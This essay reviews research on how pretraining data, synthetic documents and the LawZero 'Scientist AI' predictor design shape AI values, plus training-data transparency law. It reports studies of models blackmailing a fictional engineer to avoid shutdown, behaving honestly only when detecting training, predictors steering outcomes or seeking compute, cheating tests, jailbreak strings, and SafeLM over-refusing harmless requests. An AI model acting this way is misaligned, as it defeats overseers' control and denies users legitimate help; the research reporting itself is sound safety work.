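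Developers often set these weights by training small models on different mixtures and comparing their test scores. Tice and colleagues note that DCLM, a large open corpus, was tuned heavily on tests of general knowledge, school science, mathematics and physical common sense. Test scores are evidence of which text helps a model pass those tests, but someone has to decide that the model's purpose is to pass them.

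### What current filters remove

Dodge and Gururangan measured biases in particular filters from 2019 and 2020, and developers have since added other filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing near-duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data. It says filters for individual harms will come later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much of it, or how they checked the results.

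Researchers who publish their corpora give more detail. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers to rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They kept the higher rating when the two disagreed, because they considered missing a harmful page worse than flagging a harmless one. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier from that project to 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. They counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful, which flagged 5.5% of the tokens.

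Keyword lists still catch far more than their targets. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that they can exclude a lot of usable text. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their keywords flagged 9.36% of the documents for the last stage of pretraining. A classifier that considered the meaning of the flagged documents judged nearly half of them harmless, which would have reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

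Tice and colleagues built a blocklist to remove discussions of AI, especially of AI behaving badly. They designed it to catch all 230 relevant examples in a labelled sample, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. It removed a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, an article advising ethical developers on what not to build, and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. They accepted such errors for the sake of their experiment and say the blocklist is probably unsuitable for commercial training.

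### Teaching a model how AIs behave

They needed the list to test whether models learn to misbehave partly from text about AIs that misbehave, an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining.

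One model learned from the unfiltered text and another from the filtered text. The other two learned from a mix of about 1% documents written by language models and 99% unfiltered text. In one set of documents, AIs behave badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behave well. Both sets imitate research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

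The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One question tells the AI to design its successor and asks whether it would make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or to its own values. The researchers had another model write 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

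| Pretraining text | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | The same, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

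The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar fall on the textbook questions shows that the model did not just memorise particular answers. However, both sets of questions cover the same kinds of risk, such as deception and seeking power. A model that guessed would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% are weak evidence that either model had learned to misbehave. A later variant gives stronger evidence. Its training ended with a billion extra tokens, half of them from documents about misaligned AI, and it chose the misaligned answer 74% of the time before post-training and 46% afterwards.

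Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the shutdown example suggests why. To lower the ideal figure from 75% to 9% by deletion, a developer would have to find and delete 145 of the 150 passages that show resistance. Adding about 1,470 passages that show acceptance would have the same effect, without the developer having to find any that show resistance.

Post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They attribute the small rise in the best model's score, from 9% to 13%, to post-training data that covered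 misuse by people instead of misconduct by AIs.

Further training on programming and multiple-choice questions did not undo the benefit, but training on harmful advice did. After the researchers trained the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four gave broadly misaligned answers to unrelated questions. After training on risky financial advice, the model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

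The models trained on synthetic documents about aligned AI also scored lower on general ability, averaging between 45% and 47% across seven tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. The largest losses came from adding the documents throughout pretraining, which lowered the score in school science from 85% to 74%. Each version cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained only one of each, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance. They also acknowledge that simple two-choice questions measure a small model's stated choices, which are a poor guide to how a capable agent acts.

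### From small models to commercial ones

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the same documents on a larger model. They trained copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on 340 million tokens about either aligned or misaligned AI. They then trained these copies and an untouched one to reason about mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training.

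On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and they shrank further on the textbook questions. In seven chat-based tests, the two kinds of document usually produced similar results, though the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents, such as one that gave them impossible programming tasks to see whether they would cheat.

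The effect on the original questions reappeared, so the result was reproduced but not extended. The failure to extend it matters more than the successful replication, because developers care about what agents do. The researchers caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or the documents may have come too late in training.

Anthropic reported more success two months later. In earlier tests, some of its models had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training had not covered such situations, and that the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

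The researchers trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories targeted the blackmail test, yet the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, though it has no systematic evidence of how their effect changes with scale.

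Differences in the documents might explain why Anthropic's result was better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's documents described AIs facing particular dilemmas, while Anthropic's also described a whole character and the reasons behind it. But in Tice and colleagues' experiments, stories about kind AIs, including versions of classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, had little effect. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's later training reinforced the values in the documents, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. No experiment has separated these explanations.

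Documents can also be less efficient than conversations. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1% by training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash first on documents about its supposed traits and then on conversations that display them, and credits the conversations with establishing the traits robustly.

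However, the effect of fine-tuning on conversations can depend on the text the model was trained on beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, a difference that the fine-tuning data alone would not explain.

### Removing facts and removing bad examples

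Filtering works best against specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed weapons-related biology from the text they used to train models of 6.9 billion parameters. On one version of a test of this knowledge, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their general abilities did not suffer. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as someone with a downloaded copy of the model might. The filtered models were substantially resistant to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a prompt contained it, so filtering offers less protection when a model is connected to a search engine. Adding false biology to the training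 text did not help and sometimes raised the models' scores on the test.

Removing examples of bad conduct has had less consistent results. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on progressively richer versions of a corpus. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training and further, harmless training in mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
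|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with the safest rating | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus harmful pages rewritten to explain their dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The full method, which also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, reduced the rate to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained only on safe text never learns to respond to anything else. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found that training only on safe data produced the least safe models.

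The contrast with weapons biology makes sense because a model is unlikely to infer a missing fact about a virus, but it can probably learn from ordinary novels and news how to deceive or threaten someone. Developers therefore have a reason to remove text if they want to keep particular facts from a model, and to keep some bad examples and explain them if they want it to behave well.

Rewriting a page to explain its subject involves further choices. One page that Maini and colleagues rewrote described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a parent talks with a child about "a very painful part of our history", and the opening mentions neither the city nor the year. This may be a good way to teach a model that lynching was wrong, but it teaches less well what happened.

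Later tests were less favourable to SafeLM, the model that came out of this work. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but Minder and colleagues, using different tests, found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of them, while their own comparable models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they replaced SafeLM's post-training with their own, the rate fell to 17.3%, so most of the excess probably came from post-training, not the corpus. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare. The model also produced unsafe text when attackers added an optimised string to the prompt or supplied the first words of its answer.

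### When to add the text, and how long it lasts

Minder and colleagues tested whether a model retains values better if its training data includes them from the start of pretraining. They used a language model to write short first-person comments based on a list of values, then inserted the comments into about a tenth of the documents. Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining, while others saw the same comments only at the end.

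The early comments had a greater effect on the values the models expressed. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, models trained on the comments early chose the risky option less often than models trained on them late. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. This suggests that the advantage increases with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are much smaller than commercial models.

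Models that saw the comments at either stage resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers better than models without the comments, but seeing the comments early brought no extra benefit there. The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the style and values of the comments.

Other studies give different answers about timing. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained on text about aligned AI throughout pretraining gave the misaligned answer 13% of the time, compared with 15% for a model trained on a tenth as much of this text, only at the end of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the pretrained models were safest when safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through. When the models generated text using a method that avoids harmful continuations, starting at the beginning was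 best. These studies used different documents and tests, so their results do not strictly contradict one another, but they give developers no general rule about timing.

The amount of text probably matters too. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers instead. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as much synthetic text, and its effect survived even though their post-training was much longer.

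Pretraining text that has no visible effect on a model's ordinary behaviour can still affect what the model learns later. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments on small models in an artificial world where each task had a correct and a misaligned version. When a model was trained to give misaligned answers on the hardest task, the misalignment spread further to other areas if its pretraining had contained more of the misaligned version. The artificial world is too simple to show how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

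### Who chooses the lessons

The best argument for using data to align models is that somebody has to choose the data anyway. The unfiltered model that scored 45% learned from a corpus that people had tuned to raise test scores, so it was not a neutral starting point. A developer who ignores how the corpus portrays AI still trains on whatever portrayal it contains. This is a good reason to measure the effects of a corpus, but it doesn't support any particular set of values.

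Tice and colleagues exclude the question of which values to choose from their study, but their test still reflects a value judgment. In the question about designing a successor, the aligned answer is to follow the developers' specification, whatever it contains. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the models that saw comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. People disagree about such cases, and the list of values behind the comments favours one side.

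Values can also enter a corpus in forms that are hard to recognise. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents, organisations that consider animal welfare are more efficient and innovative, without any explicit claim that people ought to care about animals. The documents also cite trusted institutions, which the researchers found especially effective. They concede in a footnote that compassion and efficiency can conflict. A meat company could use the same method to associate cheap farming with good results. Users of a model trained on either kind of document would see only its answers and could seldom trace them to particular documents.

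*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post from June 2026, raises a different worry, that a capable model might recognise synthetic stories as fabricated and come to distrust the people who wrote them, like a child who discovers that its parents lied about the world. Commenters replied that no evidence supports this and that models have no reason to expect their training text to be unselected. They also suggested telling the model that the stories are synthetic. The worry is speculative, as its author admits, but labelling the stories would take little effort. LawZero plans to go further by marking text as fact or as somebody's claim.

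Filtering raises the same question of authority, because it removes text for every user of the model. A vaccine researcher may need the biology that a terrorist should not have. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without such knowledge and give trusted users access to a separate database. Anthropic is studying modular pretraining, which confines the knowledge to parts of the model that the company can switch on or off. With either method, a company can revise its decision later but still has to decide whom to trust.

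The main uncertainty is how the choice of text affects large models. There is good evidence that it can keep specific knowledge out of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the reasoning does not depend on size, although a more capable model might reconstruct some of what is missing. The evidence for instilling values is mixed. Anthropic's documents changed how its models act, but in OpenAI's experiment the documents had little effect beyond questions closely related to them. A developer who relies on a corpus to make a model safe therefore has to test the finished agent, because these studies don't make it possible to predict its behaviour from the corpus alone.

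## The Scientist AI, a predictor designed to be disinterested

LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed attempt so far at a predictor without preferences. Developers can change what a model learns by deleting or adding training text, but Scientist AI would keep the text and learn to estimate whether statements are true. A model that learns to continue manifestos also learns to write them, while a system that estimates truth can treat a manifesto as evidence about its author. Fornasiere and colleagues hope to approximate a "disinterested witness" in this way.

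### From raw text to an answer

The first step, contextualization, rewrites every item in the raw data as a true statement. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results become statements of fact. Everything else becomes a report of who said what, with the source and date. For example, the dataset would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. If someone flooded the internet with such claims, the system would learn more about the people who make them and would not have to accept the claims as true.

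The system then trains a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The ideal estimate is a Bayesian posterior based on the contextualized dataset and a prior over causal models, which are programs that specify what causes what. No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so the network approximates it.

Little text qualifies as fact, so the network also needs to learn about truth from claims. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. If the record is that an author wrote X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and it might also propose that the author wrote X to sell something. The Predictor estimates the probability of each proposal, and training adjusts those estimates according to how well they explain all the data together.

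LawZero gives the example of a user who enters a statement that a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns the statement a probability of 55%. Before releasing this number, the outer code, called the Scaffold, uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It has the Predictor estimate how likely a designated harm is if the user sees the answer, and how likely it is if the user sees nothing. The first estimate is 30%, which the Scaffold treats as too high, so it returns "noprediction".

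The formal rule compares log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the chance of harm without an answer is 10%. Then

added risk = ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 1.35.

If the threshold is 1, the code withholds the answer. If the user would probably have managed without help and the chance of harm was already 25%, the added risk is 0.25, so the code releases the answer.

### What training may not reward

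A Predictor that can estimate the effects of its answers might learn to choose answers for those effects. To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues require consequence invariance, which means that the training objective, the update rule and the rule for selecting checkpoints contain no signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers.

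The formal version uses the shuffles of the future that LawZero also uses to define a neutral predictor. For a shuffle *σ*, let *σQ* be the Predictor that answers each question as *Q* answers the shuffled question. The objective *J* and each training step from *Q* to *Q*′ must satisfy

*J*(*σQ*) = *J*(*Q*)

Pr(*σQ* → *σQ*′) = Pr(*Q* → *Q*′).

Training must give the same score to two Predictors that differ only in which of two equally likely futures they favour.

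This rules out reinforcement learning from the results of predictions. It also rules out releasing several checkpoints and keeping the one whose forecasts later prove most accurate, because that would favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gives the further reason that a system rewarded in training for lower future errors could gain by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

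The ban also covers selecting for good consequences. A developer who learns that one checkpoint's answers led to poisonings may not use that fact to choose another checkpoint, and has to rely on the guardrail instead. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, and developers may add records of what happened to the dataset for a later training run.

The formal condition still permits some steering. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that rises or falls by 1 at each step. If the published probability of a rise is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate. One of the permitted shuffles swaps up and down, so a Predictor that is itself invariant and forecasts a 60% chance of a rise at −3 must forecast 40% at 3. It cannot steer the number to 5 from everywhere, because it would need to forecast more than 50% at both −3 and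 3. But it can forecast 75% whenever the number is negative and 25% whenever it is positive, which pulls the number back towards 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mirror symmetry does not protect against this.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training might still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. In June 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a theorem that limits the probability of this:

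probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The designers first specify a harmful event, *H*, and a limit on acceptable risk. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than that limit, compared with never answering any question. In the theorem, this increase is measured using the ideal posterior, which may be wrong about the world.

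Predictors can be grouped into narrow bands by their training loss. In each band, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous. *R*_shell is the largest of these fractions, and *C*_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. If *R*_shell is one in a billion and *C*_bad is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million at every stage of training.

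The dangerous fraction in each band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average across bands cannot be higher. This proof is short, but showing that the product is small is hard because nobody can directly compute either number. With the same *R*_shell, a *C*_bad of a billion would give a meaningless limit of 100%.

The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, only a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make all 10,000. This is an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption, because a network with a single blind spot, such as treating all flattery as harmless, could make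 most of the mistakes together.

Being rare among random networks would not be enough to keep dangerous Predictors from emerging in training. Accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it rewards accuracy. The argument for a small *C*_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no similar signal favouring harm. Dangerous Predictors could become common only if they shared some feature that training favours. To test for this, researchers could compare Predictors with equal loss and check whether the dangerous ones differ in, for example, the size of their gradients. Finding many dangerous Predictors at the same loss would refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find them would not prove it.

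LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accurately describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The announcement also says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", which is at best true of the Predictor alone, because the complete system withheld the answer about the toxin regardless of how accurate it was.

The theorem covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, manipulated data, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on top of one. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

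The wider safety argument also depends on the assumption that even the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. But small risks can accumulate across answers. If 100 answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of a disaster and the effects add up, the risk rises from one in a million to about one in 6,700. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 for each answer's increase in log-odds would block none of them.

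### Choices that remain with people

The argument assumes that the prior and the dataset are purely "epistemic inputs", meaning that nobody has arranged them to bring about a particular outcome. But even designers with good intentions have to choose them. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, yet the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, which someone must also choose.

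They also answer a version of the malign-prior argument. They say that a posterior that assigned a high probability to a malicious agent would also assign a high probability to harm by that agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply works if the agent is part of the world the Predictor is modelling. In Christiano's argument, however, the manipulators control the predictions themselves, so they could make the posterior assign a low probability to harm. The Predictor would then count as safe under the theorem, which measures danger by that same posterior.

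Someone also has to decide which records to treat as facts. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while Bengio classed even claims in scientific papers as things people have said. The formal design allows the people who build the contextualization process to treat some scientific statements as facts. It sets requirements for that process but does not include a finished algorithm.

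Attributing claims by default is still better than using ordinary labels. A developer who recorded the 1990 tumour counts from the dioxin study as fact would settle the pathologists' dispute in advance. If the developer instead recorded all three readings as claims, the Predictor would have to estimate how many rats had cancer.

Contested moral claims enter the same way. People can agree that someone said "torture is wrong", whatever they think of torture or moral truth, but the Explainer must also consider whether a recorded claim is true. Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" as an expression of preference, with no truth to estimate. Somebody has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is more like that sentence or a claim about the shape of the Earth. They say that their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value and that the system is not guaranteed to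 find moral truth.

The definition of harm is a more obvious value judgment. After an audience member asked how the guardrail would fit into a larger system, Bengio raised the question of who defines right and wrong, and said this should be a social choice, "hopefully in a democracy". One possible *H* in the formal paper is that a single actor's economic, computational or political resources pass a specified level. People disagree about what that level should be.

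Bengio and colleagues say that *H* need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. However, *H* also affects training somewhat, because they require training to give some minimum weight to questions about *H*. This weighting doesn't change the ideal answers, but when computing power is limited, it influences which errors training removes.

Measuring the threshold in log-odds is another judgment. A limit of 1 on added log-odds treats an increase from one in a million to 2.7 in a million the same as an increase from 10% to 23%, although the second adds about 77,000 times as much probability. A limit on added probability would treat them very differently, and no data can show which scale is right.

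Not answering can also cause harm. If a doctor asks whether a mixture that a patient has swallowed is poisonous, withholding the answer could kill the patient. Bengio and colleagues assume that not answering is the cautious option and say that situations where it isn't need separate analysis. Their rule gives an answer no credit for saving lives unless the designers count the deaths it would prevent as part of *H*.

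Finally, the outer code chooses among self-consistent predictions, and its choice can determine whether a bank fails. One permitted criterion is to pick the prediction with the lowest estimated chance of *H*, which builds a preference into the code even if the Predictor has none.

LawZero does not deny any of this. It replies mainly that people can audit these choices because they are in explicit code and stated criteria instead of a network's weights. It describes the Predictor as neither a sycophant, a schemer nor a saint. Fornasiere and colleagues add that human science need not aspire to such neutrality. They call it "rightly situated" because human interests shape the questions scientists ask, and they see this partiality as a condition of responsibility. They want a disinterested machine because nobody yet knows whether AI can handle that responsibility. This is a reasonable defence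 of the Predictor, but it also means that "disinterested" describes only one component of the product.

### Learning causes without acting

A system that only studies records may be unable to learn what causes some outcomes. Suppose 10% of people who take a vitamin fall ill, compared with 20% of those who don't. The vitamin might protect them, or healthier people might be more likely to buy it. More records of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right. If someone gave the vitamin to people who don't normally take it, 10% would fall ill under the first explanation and 20% under the second. A Predictor with a 50:50 prior forecasts 15%, and one with a 90:10 prior in favour of the vitamin forecasts 11%. The forecast still depends on the prior however many of these records the system studies, even though it is a pure predictor.

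LawZero answers that the dataset can include randomised trials that people have already run, and that the causal models cannot let later events cause earlier ones. People can also run new experiments and add the results to a later dataset. Where two theories fit the evidence equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. These answers are adequate where someone has done the right experiment. Elsewhere, the forecast depends on the prior, and somebody outside the Predictor has to decide which experiments are worth their cost and risk.

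When an audience member asked which part might prove hardest, Bengio said he worried that the meanings of unobserved statements could drift. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "a well-informed person would say X". The two meanings agree on most training data but differ when the system knows something that people don't. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" in the talk's title. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions to prevent this drift, because a wrong meaning would explain the data less well. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, and suggest testing whether a system answers differently about "X" and "someone said X".

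### Competing with agents, and becoming one

Companies mostly want AI that acts. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026, doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable than existing models, because if it were, companies would be investing more in it. Bengio replied that companies had not understood the idea, partly because the mathematics was still unpublished, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to their current methods. LawZero could reuse most of the data and techniques behind existing models. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor would retain everything needed to predict the next word, but they have not tested this.

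Cost is a more immediate obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model at the level of the leading companies would cost billions. Critics say the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. A completely new model would come only "maybe at the end". A guardrail is a more modest product than a new model, and customers can use it while keeping their agents.

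The Predictor could also become part of an agent. A program can query it for the probability that each action would achieve a goal, then take the action with the highest probability. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero intends to build agents from such queries, covering a safety goal as well as the user's goal, and that the same kind of mathematics can provide similar guarantees. The June paper leaves the safety of these agents to future work. Somebody could also remove the guardrail, as Bengio concedes, and then the Predictor's lack of preferences would not protect against its user's goals.

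### Experiments so far

LawZero's list of research in late November 2026 included no test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor. For its experimental paper, researchers used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by switching parts of it off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Developers sometimes switch parts of a network off during training, so a model might use this ability to detect that it is in training, and then might be honest only during training. This makes the result relevant to LawZero's concerns, but the experiment does not show whether contextualization or consequence invariance works.

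Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the design more directly by fine-tuning an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and contextualized data, then looking for gains in safety and reasoning. Success would be encouraging, but the safety argument assumes that the Predictor starts from random weights. A pretrained model has already learned to imitate people with goals, so dangerous Predictors might be much more common from the start.

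## Whether these choices can be audited

LawZero defends the value judgments in its design partly by arguing that outsiders can inspect them in readable code. Auditors of most commercial systems have much less to read. They may want to know what the developer chose, what difference the choice made, or what preferences the finished system has, and each question needs separate evidence. For example, a hospital could have a complete list of the records used to build its predictor and still not know how the forecasts would change with different records.

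### What the developer chose

Lawmakers have focused on training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form. The provider identifies the model, lists its public, private, crawled, user and synthetic data, and explains how it respected limits on text mining and removed illegal content. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the provider must also name the websites that supplied the most data.

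A provider can complete this form without mentioning some influential choices. The section on processing covers text-mining limits and illegal content, so it doesn't require the provider to mention the weight given to each source or a quality classifier that favours newspapers from richer schools.

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 criteria for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 did worst, with 33% and 25%. Where the form called for a plain answer about data use, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

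These scores measure how well a provider filled in the template. Bria AI, which reported training only on licensed data, scored 87% and 95%, but the template requires relatively little disclosure about such data.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By then many more summaries existed. The AI Accountability Lab counts them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* and describes how hard the researchers had to search for those of Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

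California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, a list that would fit almost any leading model. xAI is challenging the law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court heard from the company on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

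Orr objects that even more detail about what a dataset contains would reveal little about why developers put it there. Developers build datasets by trial and error but afterwards describe a tidy sequence of steps, which makes it hard to see that they ever had an alternative.

Disclosure varies greatly between companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, but 55 of the items were new, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Companies scored 31% on how they acquired data and only 15% on five properties of that data, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 disclosed none of these properties. IBM disclosed all five and scored 95 overall, which suggests that the others could disclose more. Only about half of the companies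 described their training stages and the objective of each, which an auditor would need in order to identify the scoring rule.

Some judgments are public but look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 such tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. It would score 80% under this rule, but 30% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and disclosed it, but did not have to identify it as a judgment that underestimating a model's dangerous abilities is worse than overestimating them.

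Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the steps at which developers make such judgments. Developers would have to identify where their own decisions fall on it, including when to stop testing. This seems better targeted than the training-data summaries because it could cover scoring and stopping rules and does not require regulators to agree on the right choice. It would still depend on developers reporting honestly, and a disclosed choice may have had no effect.

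### What difference a choice made

The most direct way to measure the effect of a choice is to retrain the system with only that choice changed. Tice and colleagues did this by changing the text about AI, and Farquhar and colleagues did it by changing the horizon. For a small system, this takes almost no effort. Someone auditing the levee software can change the flood probability from 0.4 to 0.2 and see the recommendation reverse.

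Auditing these choices by retraining is expensive for language models. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. An auditor testing six choices, with three runs of each altered version and three of the original to measure chance variation, would need 21 runs, which would cost $42 million at that price. Choices can also interact, and testing every combination of six choices with two options each would require 64 versions of the model. Smaller models are cheaper to retrain, but OpenAI's experiment with alignment documents gives a reason to doubt that their results apply to large ones.

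Stopping rules are an exception. A developer who saved checkpoints during training can give them to an auditor, who can compare their behaviour without training anything.

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. The auditor supplies a finished model, an output to explain and one training example. The method returns an estimate of how much the output would change if the developer had left that example out:

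change in output ≈ (1/*n*) · *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *e*.

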